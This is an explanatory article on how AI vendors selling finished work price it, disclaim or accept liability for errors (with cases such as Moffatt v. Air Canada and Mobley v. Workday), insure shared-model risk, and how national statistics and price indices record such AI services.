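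Revenue may fall simply because a company has changed how it charges. Dong recalls that revenue at Splunk, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, dipped for a time when it moved from selling licences to subscriptions. A company that switches from annual seats to payment by result could see the same dip even if every customer stays, because it collects its money later.

Selland expects AI developers to take customers first from personal productivity software, where one person can decide to switch and loses little. He expects systems of record such as Salesforce and Workday to lose business later, one workflow at a time. If he is right, renewal rates for note-taking and document tools should fall well before those for customer databases. If both fall at once, a weak economy or a general cut in software budgets would be a more likely cause.

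## Who pays when the work is wrong

Suppose the retailer's AI tells a shopper that she can return a coat within 90 days, when the limit is 30. She sends it back on day 60. The retailer honours the promise and loses $200, because the coat is out of season. The vendor charged $0.99 for the conversation. Three kinds of protection might help the retailer or the shopper, and they are easy to confuse:

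- a forgone fee, where the vendor doesn't charge for a task that failed, which would save the retailer $0.99
- contractual compensation, where the vendor has promised to reimburse the buyer's loss, which could be worth $200
- legal liability, where an injured person can claim under the general law, whatever the vendor and the buyer agreed with each other

Under outcome pricing alone, the buyer's only compensation for wrong work is not being charged the fee, and here the buyer might not get even that. The shopper left the chat satisfied, so under Fin's rules the conversation counts as a resolution and the retailer pays for the wrong answer. Riskified's chargeback guarantee goes further, because Riskified pays for the fraudulent order instead of just waiving its fee.

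### What the contracts promise

In a typical business software contract, the vendor disclaims warranties, which means it doesn't promise that the program will be accurate or suit the buyer's purpose. It also caps any remaining liability, often at the fees the buyer paid over the previous 12 months. The usual justification for these limits is that the vendor sells the same program to thousands of buyers and can't know what each will do with it.

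A retailer that buys 6,000 resolutions a month at $0.99 each pays about $71,000 a year. If one resolution in 1,000 costs it $200, it loses $14,400 a year, well below a liability cap equal to a year's fees. If a faulty update misinforms 1,000 shoppers in one week, it loses $200,000, and the cap limits its recovery to about a third of that. The retailer can recover money only if the vendor has broken a promise, so the disclaimer can matter more than the cap.

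Intercom charges for Fin by result, but under its *Additional Product Terms* it "makes no representations or warranties and provides no indemnities with respect to Output". The terms also forbid customers to rely on any output without independently evaluating it, including by human review. This is hard to do because Fin is meant to answer shoppers without an employee, and a retailer that checked every reply before it went out would pay for both the employee and the resolution.

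Other clauses could make the retailer compensate the vendor. The product terms classify Fin's answers as the customer's data. Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) make the customer "solely responsible for the accuracy, content and legality" of its data and require it to indemnify Intercom against third parties' claims relating to that data. Together, these clauses suggest that the retailer would have to pay for the defence and any damages if a misled shopper sued Intercom. A court might not read them so broadly, and large customers can negotiate their own contracts. Salesforce may also rewrite the terms now that it owns Fin.

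Intercom's *Service Level Agreement* lets a customer cancel the AI agent and recover prepaid fees for the rest of the term if the agent misses its availability target two months in a row. However, the product terms state that no service level agreement applies to AI products, so a buyer should get written confirmation of which document applies. Neither document covers mistakes the agent makes while it is available.

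Similar clauses are common elsewhere. Helpshift, which also sells customer-service software, uses almost the same wording on accuracy in its *Product Specific Terms*. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service* require customers to check any factual claim in the output. Cognition's guarantee covers only the total value of Devin's work, so it wouldn't reimburse a customer for a day-long website outage caused by one faulty change.

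Model developers use the same approach with application companies. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for evaluating their accuracy. An application company that buys on these terms will find it hard to recover a loss from OpenAI. If the application company has also disclaimed responsibility to the retailer, the retailer bears the loss. The retailer is still responsible to the shopper, and usually can't disclaim that responsibility as freely because the shopper is a consumer.

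### Software or a service?

A call centre or a bookkeeper is in a different legal position. Under English law, for example, a contract for services includes an implied promise to use reasonable care and skill. Courts judge a professional against a reasonably competent member of the same profession, and a client who sues for negligence must show that the work fell below that standard and caused a loss. A supplier that makes a mistake despite taking reasonable care may owe nothing. Service firms also cap their liability, but they seldom tell clients not to rely on the work.

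There is a good case for holding a seller of finished work to the service standard, because it chooses the model, decides how much testing to do and controls the updates, and the buyer usually can't see any of this. Foundation Capital's original argument for "service as software" was that the seller of a service is responsible for the result, but the standard terms give sellers much less responsibility than that.

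The argument against holding the vendor liable is that the buyer also controls part of the job. The AI answers from the retailer's help pages and follows the retailer's instructions. Intercom says the customer must supply suitable content and test Fin's training before using it. It would be hard to call a vendor negligent because its AI repeated a returns policy that the retailer forgot to update.

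A contract could divide responsibility for errors by cause. Suppose 50 of the retailer's 72 costly errors in a year come from an out-of-date help page, and the AI made up the other 22 answers. A vendor that paid only for the made-up answers would owe $4,400, or about $0.06 per resolution. To tell the two kinds of error apart, someone would have to check what the AI had read before each wrong answer. The vendor probably has logs of that, but the buyer would want to see them too.

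Applying the reasonable-care standard to AI would still require deciding what counts as careless, which the error rate alone doesn't determine. An employee who misquotes a policy once in 1,000 calls is probably not careless, but an AI vendor with the same error rate might be if it released an update without testing it or left a known fault in place for a month.

### The business that used the chatbot: Moffatt v. Air Canada

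In the best-known case about a chatbot's mistake, the business that used the chatbot had to pay. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when Air Canada's chatbot suggested he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the airline's website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund. In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

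Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the lawyer Barry Sookman, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it negligently gave him misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

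The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A retailer that accepts a vendor's standard terms is responsible for checking the AI's answers, and on the tribunal's reasoning, it can't expect shoppers to do the checking. If Air Canada had bought a chatbot on Fin's terms and the vendor had waived its fee, the airline would have saved $0.99.

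Moffatt claimed only against Air Canada, so the tribunal did not decide whether a supplier could have been liable. The airline gave no evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot, and apparently didn't rely on any disclaimer on its website. Sookman thinks a company might have defended itself by showing that the answer, though wrong, was not negligent. He later added that the chatbot reportedly did not use AI. The decision therefore applies an old principle, that businesses are responsible for their automated tools, and it does not bind other courts.

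### The vendor as agent: Mobley v. Workday

A vendor can also be sued directly. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them turned him down, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

*Algorithm as Agent*, Chang's September 2026 essay for the *Stanford Law Review*, explains the legal theory. American laws against job discrimination define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be such an agent. According to Mobley, its software recommended some candidates and rejected others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way". Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages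 a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

In May 2025 the judge let the age-discrimination claim against Workday proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period covered. Unlike a human recruiter's prejudice, which affects applicants to one company, a fault in a widely used screening product could affect applicants to thousands.

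Workday has mostly failed to narrow the case in 2026. In March, Lin held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law, according to HR Dive (2026). On 22 June she allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly ran the tools from its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as stand-ins for disability. In July she refused Workday's request for an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's case timeline, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

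These rulings determine which claims can proceed, not whether the software discriminated. Workday denies that it did, saying its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions. Discrimination may be hard to prove because in June the court held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data.

The agency theory is weakest on control, because an agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, and employers can't inspect the rules that Workday's software applies. A vendor could therefore argue that it is an independent contractor and falls outside the statutes. Chang answers that the right to control is enough even if nobody uses it, and that employers keep that right because they can overrule a rejection, switch off a feature or end the contract. Chang would exempt a vendor that supplies only a searchable database and doesn't score candidates.

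If higher courts accept that distinction, selling finished work would carry more legal risk than selling a tool. A vendor that delivers a shortlist takes part in the decision more clearly than one whose program helps a recruiter write it. But the theory depends on the words "any agent" in particular discrimination laws, so it would not help a shopper who got wrong information about a coat from an AI.

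The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Someone harmed by an application company's product might then have a claim against the developer of the model inside it, whatever the two companies had agreed.

### The EU's new product liability rules

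The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) will make it easier to claim for physical harm. Under the directive, a person harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive replaces a 1985 law and expressly includes software, even when customers use it over the internet by subscription. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

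Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| Harm | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the owner uses it only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the data are used for work |
| Financial loss without any of the above | No |
| Discrimination or invasion of privacy | No |

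These rules would not cover Moffatt's lost fare, Mobley's rejected applications or the retailer's loss on the coat. They also would not cover most errors in bookkeeping, customer service or contract review, because those errors cost money without hurting anyone or breaking anything. Other national laws may still allow a claim for those losses.

Suppose instead that the AI tells a shopper to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure her. The directive excludes "services as such" and does not treat information as a product, so a vendor that sells finished answers might argue that it supplied a service, or only information. However, the directive covers software however it is supplied, and a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. The vendor's argument looks weak if it built the AI it runs, and stronger if it is a call centre using somebody else's. Courts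 will have to decide when a false answer is a defect in the software.

Where the directive does apply, the chain of disclaimers can't limit an injured person's claim. If a defective model made the application company's product unsafe, she can claim the full amount from either the application company or the model developer, and they can argue afterwards about how to share it. A company that can still update its AI remains responsible for it after the sale.

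Claimants will have less trouble with evidence than Mobley has had. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, and can order a company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. In many EU countries, legal advice from a company's in-house lawyers isn't privileged.

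The rules will start at different times in different countries. In summer 2026, the law firm Reed Smith counted only three countries that had finished writing the directive into national law: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known public progress. A directive generally can't be used directly against a private company, so an injured person in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older law for now.

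### Putting errors into the price

A vendor that agrees to pay for its errors can treat them as another cost of each task. If a share q of resolutions leads to a claim and the average claim is L, the expected cost is qL per resolution. With c for the cost of an attempt, s for the success rate and p for the price, as before, the gross margin becomes

1 − (c/s + qL)/p

The table uses the vendor that spends $0.33 per paid resolution, charges $0.99 and has a margin of 66% before errors.

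| Costly errors per 1,000 resolutions | Average claim | Expected cost per resolution | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $200 | $0.10 | 56% |
| 1 | $200 | $0.20 | 46% |
| 3 | $200 | $0.60 | 6% |
| 1 | $1,000 | $1.00 | −35% |

At $200 per claim, the vendor breaks even at about 3.3 costly errors per 1,000, so it could be 99.6% accurate and still lose money. Mistakes also cost more on some support questions than on others, so a vendor might accept liability for parcel queries but exclude questions about medicines or credit.

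A vendor has more reason to prevent errors when it has to pay for them. Suppose an extra check costs $0.05 per attempt and halves the number of costly errors from one per 1,000. At a 60% success rate, the check adds about $0.08 to the cost of each resolution and saves $0.10 in claims, so a vendor that pays for errors will use it. A vendor that has disclaimed liability will skip the check to save the $0.08, unless it expects the extra errors to drive customers away.

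### Why shared errors are harder to insure

The same average error cost of $0.20 per resolution can involve very different risks. A vendor with 10 million resolutions a year, for example, would earn a gross profit of about $6.6 million before errors. If its mistakes are unrelated, it can expect about 10,000 claims a year, costing $2 million in total. In most years the number of claims will be within about 200 of 10,000, so the vendor can budget for them and needs little insurance.

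Now suppose the claims come instead from a faulty update that happens once in ten years and causes 100,000 costly errors, about four days' worth of resolutions, before anyone notices. The average cost is still $2 million a year, but the vendor pays nothing for nine years and then $20 million, or three years of gross profit, in the tenth.

An insurer can spread this risk if vendors' faults are independent of each other. With 100 such vendors, it should expect about ten faulty updates a year, and more than 20 less than once in a thousand years. But many application companies run on the same few models. If a model that all 100 vendors use has a fault, they all claim in the same year, and insuring more of these vendors only increases the insurer's losses that year.

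The next table assumes that the insurer holds enough money to pay the claims shown, and that its investors want a return of 8% a year on the amount above expected claims. All the figures are invented.

| | Faults at separate vendors | One fault in a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $200 million | $200 million |
| Claims the insurer must be able to pay | $400 million | $2,000 million |
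| Yearly return to investors | $16 million | $144 million |
| Premium per resolution | $0.22 | $0.34 |
| Vendor's gross margin | 44% | 32% |

The vendors make the same number of errors on average in both columns, but sharing a model costs each of them another 13 cents per resolution. An insurer could reduce the problem by limiting how many of its customers use any one model, if it knows which models they use. Vendors often route work among several models and change them within months, so the insurer would have to update this information regularly.

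### What insurers cover

Existing business insurance policies fit AI errors badly. A general liability policy mainly covers bodily injury and property damage, so it wouldn't pay for the coat, whether a person or an AI made the mistake. A technology errors-and-omissions policy covers customers' financial losses from faulty technical work, and a professional indemnity policy covers negligent advice. Insurers wrote many of these policies before AI did such work. A policy that doesn't mention AI may cover its errors, but the policyholder might find out only after making a claim.

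Some insurers are now explicitly excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover in January 2026. An insurer that adopts one can refuse a claim arising from an AI's output, even though it would have paid if an employee had caused the same injury. Reed Smith advises companies selling in the EU to compare their product liability, cyber and technology policies with the new directive, paying close attention to exclusions and the countries covered.

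Specialised insurance is available, but the market is young. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover that can pay when an AI performs worse than it did in its initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, links insurance to an audit against a standard it helped write. All three gain if companies believe AI errors are serious and insurable.

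An insurer with few past claims to study has to rely on evidence about the product, usually test results, logs, an incident plan and a list of what the AI may do without a person's approval. For example, if an employee must approve any refund above $100, the loss on any refund the AI issues alone is limited to $100. Vendors know their own weaknesses better than the insurer does, so those most eager to buy cover may be the ones that expect to make claims.

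Insurance can also weaken the incentive to avoid errors. A vendor whose policy paid every claim would again save money by skipping the $0.05 check. Insurers therefore make the policyholder pay the first part of a loss. This suits a vendor that can predict and pay its $2 million of routine claims, and it might buy cover only for losses above $5 million a year.

A vendor's liability insurance should not reassure a buyer much, because it pays only what the vendor legally owes. If the contract says the vendor owes nothing for wrong output, the insurer won't pay the buyer, however large the policy.

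### Work that needs a licence

In law, accounting and medicine, a company can't sell work and simply disclaim responsibility for it. The rules vary by country, but a licensed lawyer usually has to answer for legal advice, a registered auditor has to sign an audit opinion, and a clinician normally has to approve a prescription. Lawyers who use generative AI still have their ordinary duties of competence and supervision under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance. Intercom's terms state that its AI products are not meant to replace "properly trained and licensed individuals".

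A seller of finished legal work has to employ lawyers or work through a law firm. Most American states bar people who aren't lawyers from owning law firms, so a startup with venture investors often needs a separate firm to give legal advice. That firm's lawyers owe the client a professional duty of care, which is more than a typical software vendor offers.

A lawyer's review is expensive, but so are the mistakes it prevents. Suppose an AI drafts a contract for $2 and a lawyer costs $160 an hour. Also suppose that one contract in 500 leads to a $10,000 claim when the lawyer reviews each for 15 minutes, but one in 100 does when the review takes three minutes.

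| | 15-minute review | 3-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $2 | $2 |
| Lawyer | $40 | $8 |
| Expected claims | $20 | $100 |
| Total | $62 | $110 |

A firm that is liable for its errors should choose the longer review. A software company that has disclaimed liability would face costs of $42 with the longer review and $10 with the shorter one, so it would choose the shorter one. These figures are invented. As AI gets more accurate, a long review may prevent too few errors to be worth $40. Until then, the review also limits how fast the business can grow. A lawyer who spends 15 minutes on each contract can approve about 32 in an eight-hour day, so ten times as many contracts require ten times as many lawyers.

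A licensed professional could approve 500 contracts a day by barely looking at them. The client would still benefit from having a licensed person to sue, but would get little of the checking that the licence is supposed to ensure. A buyer comparing such services should ask how many documents each professional signs a day.

### Does accepting liability win customers?

A vendor's promise to pay for its errors can give buyers information that a test score doesn't. Suppose a careful vendor makes one costly error per 1,000 resolutions and a careless one makes five. If each error leads to a $200 claim, covering errors would cost the careful vendor $0.20 per resolution and the careless one $1.00. If buyers will pay an extra $0.50 per resolution for this coverage, the careful vendor would gain $0.30 per resolution by offering it and the careless one would lose $0.50. Buyers could then tell the two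 apart without testing either.

A startup with $3 million in the bank can promise to cover a $20 million failure because it would go bankrupt long before paying that much. The promise may therefore cost a careless startup no more than a careful one. An insurance policy that names the buyer, or money set aside with a third party, would make the promise more credible.

The promise would also need to cover the losses that buyers worry about. A retailer losing $14,400 a year to scattered errors can absorb them and has little reason to pay much more than that for protection. It has far more reason to pay for protection against a faulty update that costs $200,000 in a week. A cap at 12 months' fees leaves most of that loss with the retailer. It is also the loss a vendor with many customers can least afford to cover, because the same update would have reached all of them.

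## How national statistics record AI work that is bought in

When a retailer pays an AI vendor to answer emails that its own employees used to answer, statisticians have to record the work differently. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Statisticians calculate it by adding up each firm's value added, which is its sales minus its intermediate inputs, the goods and services it bought from other firms and used up in production. Adding up sales would count some production twice, because the price of a coat already includes the price of its cloth. The AI work the retailer buys is an intermediate input, like its electricity. Wages are not, so value added is roughly what a firm has left for wages and profit.

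In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) explain two other ways to calculate the same total. One measures final spending by adding household and government purchases, business investment and exports, then subtracting imports. The other adds up incomes, mainly wages and profits. All three economists work at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP.

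### A retailer replaces its support staff

Suppose a large retailer sells households $100 million of goods a year, which it buys from domestic suppliers for $60 million. It pays its support staff $10 million to solve 2 million problems, or $5 each. It then replaces the staff with an AI vendor that solves the same number of problems for $1 each. For simplicity, assume the AI vendor and the goods suppliers buy nothing from anyone else.

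| $ million | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's sales | 100 | 100 |
| Goods bought | 60 | 60 |
| AI resolutions bought | 0 | 2 |
| Retailer's value added | 40 | 38 |
| – wages of support staff | 10 | 0 |
| – other wages and profit | 30 | 38 |
| AI vendor's value added | 0 | 2 |
| Goods suppliers' value added | 60 | 60 |
| GDP | 100 | 100 |

Nominal GDP (GDP at current prices) stays the same because households still spend $100 million. The $10 million of wages has become $8 million of extra profit for the retailer and $2 million of income for the vendor. The retailer's value added has fallen by 5%, even though its profit has risen.

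The retailer's value added falls only because the support staff were its own employees. If an outside call centre had done the work for $10 million, the retailer's value added would have been $30 million before the switch and $38 million after it, and the call centre would have lost the $10 million. If startups follow Bek's advice and begin with jobs that companies already outsource, the first effect of AI in the statistics could be higher value added for the buyers and lower value added for outsourcing firms.

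What happens next depends on the $8 million and on the people who lost their jobs.

| What happens | Nominal GDP | GDP at the original prices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | $100m | $100m |
| The retailer passes on the saving by cutting its prices 8% | $92m | $100m |
| The former staff produce $10m elsewhere | $110m | $110m |
| The AI vendor is abroad | $98m | $98m |

In the second row, the retailer sells the same goods for $92 million, and its profit returns to its original level. To find out whether production has changed, statisticians divide nominal GDP by a price index called a deflator. Here, $92 million divided by 0.92 is $100 million, so real GDP hasn't changed. Households have $8 million left to spend, but real GDP rises only if somebody produces more for them to buy.

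The third row includes that extra production. The gain appears in whichever industries hire the former staff, so it would not show up in retail or software figures. The gain would be $8 million if the vendor had to take $2 million worth of people and computers from other work, and smaller still if the former staff moved to less productive jobs.

In the last row, the $2 million is an import, so GDP falls by that amount. If a domestic vendor spent $0.6 million of its revenue on a foreign developer's tokens, GDP would fall by $0.6 million. Many countries outside the United States will probably see some of this effect, because they buy from American developers.

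Coyle and Poquiz (2025) warn in *Making AI Count* that automating tasks such as customer support can lower measured output even while people become better off. In the retailer's case, nominal GDP falls only if the saving reaches customers who don't spend it, or if the supplier is abroad. The warning applies more directly to services that households buy. If someone who used to pay a lawyer $500 for a letter now gets an equally good one from an AI for $20, nominal GDP falls by $480. Real GDP falls too, unless the price index treats the two letters as the same product.

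### Investment or running cost

Businesses also buy things they use for years, such as machines and software. Statisticians count these purchases as investment, which is part of final spending, and don't deduct them from the buyer's value added. The same payment to the same vendor can therefore add to GDP or not, depending on how long the buyer can use what it bought.

The BEA economists give one example of AI bought as an investment and one of AI bought as an intermediate input. In the first, a telephone company pays $100 for a custom-built AI program for customer service, and GDP includes the $100 as investment in software. In the second, a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI that writes code, and GDP counts the $25 only as part of the $100 price of the program the company later sells.

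Now suppose the retailer already runs its support on AI and each year buys $2 million of software licences that last several years. GDP is $102 million, made up of $100 million of household spending and $2 million of investment. If the vendor switches to charging per resolution and the retailer's bill stays at $2 million, GDP falls to $100 million, even though the AI answers the same emails as before.

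Part of this difference arises because GDP is measured before depreciation. If the retailer's licences depreciate by $2 million a year, net domestic product is $100 million under either contract. The fall in GDP is smaller if the vendor takes over some of the investment, for example by buying servers to run the AI. The fall also happens only once. If customers in a $30 trillion economy moved $50 billion of spending from licences to resolutions, the level of GDP would be about 0.17% lower, and growth would return to normal once the move was over.

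The international rulebook for these decisions is the System of National Accounts. The resolution adopting its latest version, the UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), passed without a vote in June 2025. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, describe how it treats AI that a customer reaches over the internet:

- A software licence of a year or longer is the customer's asset, even if the software runs in the cloud.
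- A long contract for dedicated cloud hardware can also be an asset, if the customer bears the risk of operating it.
- Access that the customer pays for by use is an intermediate input.

Under these rules, an annual software seat could count as investment if it qualifies as a licence, but a monthly seat or a payment per resolution would not. The move from seats to payment by result therefore removes some spending from measured investment. BEA's treatment of the three-month licence is consistent with these rules, but its published examples don't include annual seats, which companies use to buy much of their software.

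Countries will adopt the new version at different times, so two countries could record the same contract differently during the changeover. British GDP still follows the 2008 rules, according to the Office for National Statistics article *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, last revised in September 2026. The EU's statistical office is revising its own standards to match the new version, EU Reporter says.

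Bontadini and colleagues think even the new rules misplace AI, because a company that pays for it by use is in effect renting capital, the vendor's model and computers. They would like analysts to treat the fee as income from capital that the buyer uses. The retailer's value added would then be $40 million again, and the vendor's would be zero. This would help show which industries rely on AI. It is harder to justify as a general rule, because a shop that hires a van by the day also rents capital, and statisticians treat that fee as an intermediate input too. The correction leaves total value added about the same, because it moves income from the seller's industry to the buyer's.

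Software that a company makes for its own use raises a different problem, because statisticians value it at what it cost to make. If a company replaces $10 million of programmers' work with $2 million of AI coding and gets the same program, its measured investment falls from $10 million to $2 million. Real investment stays the same only if the price index for in-house software also falls by 80%. If the index follows programmers' pay instead, real investment appears to fall by 80%. Coyle and Poquiz expect the same problem with AI-made advertising and films, whose cost is a poor measure of their value.

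### Three price indices for the same sales

Dividing by a price index works only if the index tracks the price of what is sold. For AI work, a statistician could use the price of a seat, a token or a solved problem. These invented figures describe one country's support market over two years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI support | $100m | $120m | +20% |
| Monthly price of a seat in the support software | $100 | $110 | +10% |
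| Price per million tokens | $10 | $5 | −50% |
| Tokens used per solved problem | 20,000 | 30,000 | +50% |
| Price of a solved problem | $1.00 | $0.80 | −20% |

Real growth is the growth in spending after dividing by the change in price.

| Index | Calculation | Real growth |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 1.20 ÷ 1.10 | 9% |
| Tokens | 1.20 ÷ 0.50 | 140% |
| Solved problems | 1.20 ÷ 0.80 | 50% |

The number of solved problems rose from 100 million to 150 million, so 50% is the right answer, provided the problems were equally hard and the AI really solved them. The seat index is too low because the seat price doesn't reflect how much work the AI does. The token index is too high for two reasons. Vendors used more tokens on each problem, so the token cost of solving one fell by only 25%, from $0.20 to $0.15, although the token price halved. Tokens also made up only a fifth of the price customers paid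 in the first year.

Choosing the wrong index distorts real GDP less than these differences suggest. With the token index, vendors' real output in year 2 is $240 million instead of $150 million. But if all the buyers are businesses in the same country, the buyers' real intermediate inputs are also $90 million higher, which lowers their real value added by the same amount, so the two errors cancel. The choice of index affects real GDP when vendors sell to households or abroad, or when the purchase counts as investment.

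A price index based on solved problems can miss improvements too. It would show no change for Fin, whose price has stayed at $0.99 per solved problem while its resolution rate has risen from 23% to 76%. If an employee costs $6 for each email that the AI can't resolve, that rise cut the average cost of handling an email from $4.85 to $2.19. The index misses this saving because it comes from customers moving work from people to the AI, which statisticians usually treat as a switch between two products rather than a fall in the price of one.

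### What researchers find with real prices

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 21,024 list prices for AI models to test how much the measured change in price depends on the method. A matched-model index, which follows the price of each model from month to month, fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. A hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality and then tracks the price of a fixed level of quality, fell by about 40% a year. The matched-model index misses most of the decline because price cuts mostly come through new models, which it doesn't compare with old ones.

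*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that prices fell much faster, by 94% a year. It tracks the cheapest model at each level of test performance, whose price per token fell about 35-fold a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, which reduces the fall to 16-fold. The paper estimates that American spending on AI computing rose by 142% in 2025. The next table applies each index to that increase.

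| Index | Price change per year | Real growth |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | −7% | 160% |
| Zhu, hedonic | −40% | about 300% |
| Korinek and McKelvey | −94% | about 3,750% |

The comparison is rough because the two papers cover different periods, but the choice of index changes the answer far more than any likely error in the spending figure. The 94% probably overstates how fast prices fell for buyers, since it assumes that they always switch to the cheapest adequate model. On OpenRouter, the source of Korinek and McKelvey's prices, the average price paid hardly fell in 2025.

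Zhu's 40% is also uncertain. It depends on benchmark scores, and the scores on six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones looked as if some models had seen the questions in training. Without those six, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated gaps between them did, and the index fell much more slowly under two of the three statistical treatments Zhu tried. Across all the combinations, the annual fall was between about 29% and 59%. An agency that published such an index would have to defend these kinds of choices every month.

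The quality-adjusted price of a completed task is the statistic closest to what vendors of finished work sell, but it has the weakest data. Zhu could not establish whether this price had risen or fallen, because the only available counts of tokens per task date from the summer of 2026 and he had to apply them to all the earlier months.

### How agencies price software and AI

American agencies use several methods to measure software and cloud computing prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses matched models for software in its consumer price index and makes no hedonic adjustment, according to Zhu. For software that businesses buy ready-made, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) adjusts a BLS index of software publishers' prices for quality. For cloud computing, BEA began supplementing the BLS figures in 2023 with quality-adjusted prices from a private firm, 451 Research. Two BLS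 economists tried hedonic models for cloud services that same year, but presented them as a method the bureau might adopt later.

None of these indices is specific to AI. Highfill and colleagues expect that statisticians would have to buy private data to measure AI prices until agencies collect their own. The OECD has built an experimental index of AI model prices, which fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or nearly 60% a year. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes that BEA and BLS use benchmark scores and users' ratings to adjust software prices. Zhu's results suggest that an agency could make these adjustments with public data, but should publish a range rather than a single number.

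### Where the answered call is counted

Statisticians generally assign a business to an industry by its main activity. The North American system puts telephone call centres in administrative and support services, software publishers and cloud-computing providers in the information sector, and companies that write custom programs in professional services. A call answered for a shop could therefore count in any of these three sectors, or in retail if the shop's own staff answered it.

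Suppose a country's call centres employ 10,000 people, who answer 100 million calls a year. One company with 1,000 of those employees switches to AI and answers its 10 million calls with 50 people.

| The company's classification | Calls the industry answers | Workers | Calls per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre, before the switch | 100 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Call centre, after the switch | 100 million | 9,050 | 11,050 |
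| Software company, after the switch | 90 million | 9,000 | 10,000 |

If statisticians reclassify the company as a software business, productivity in call centres stays flat, although it now takes 950 fewer people to answer the same calls. Productivity in the software industry may not rise either. If the company adds $10 million of value with 50 workers, it produces $200,000 per worker. If the software industry already averages $200,000 per worker, that average stays the same. The gain then appears only in the productivity of the economy as a whole.

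The British economy grew by 0.4% in the second quarter of 2026, while computer programming and consultancy, the category that would include AI companies, grew by 3.7%, according to The Star's *AI boom is starting to show in UK economy's performance* (2026). Some of the category's growth could be work that used to count in other industries, and the published figure can't separate it from new output. American statistics have the same difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by the US central bank economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues, reports that companies producing AI models now make up a noticeable share of the software industry's sales.

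Product categories are little help in identifying purchases of AI work. BEA's tables have no category for AI alone, although they are detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking. Coyle and Poquiz add that business surveys mostly ask whether a firm uses AI, not how much it spends or on what, so a retailer that buys 2 million resolutions would give the same answer as one that pays for a single chatbot subscription.

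### How much do the official figures miss?

Goldman Sachs calculated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" since 2022, mostly unseen in the official figures because AI is an intermediate input, Lichtenberg (2025) reported. That is about 0.5% of American GDP, spread over three years. But an intermediate input is missing from GDP only to the extent that statisticians should have counted it as investment. The retailer's $2 million is already in GDP as part of the price of its goods. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) similarly say that AI services add nothing directly to GDP when domestic firms use them up in production, but do when they are exported or sold to final users.

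Korinek and McKelvey compile a separate "AI GDP", which treats all of a country's data centres and AI laboratories as an economy of their own that trades with everyone else. They put it at about $250 billion for the United States in 2025. They impute most of that from electricity use and the rental price of chips, assuming that half of all computing goes into research and training. Their figure for AI services alone is $164 billion, whereas Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the whole world spent about $72 billion on AI applications, models, tools and cloud services that year. Part of the gap is deliberate, because AI GDP includes free use, which brings in no revenue.

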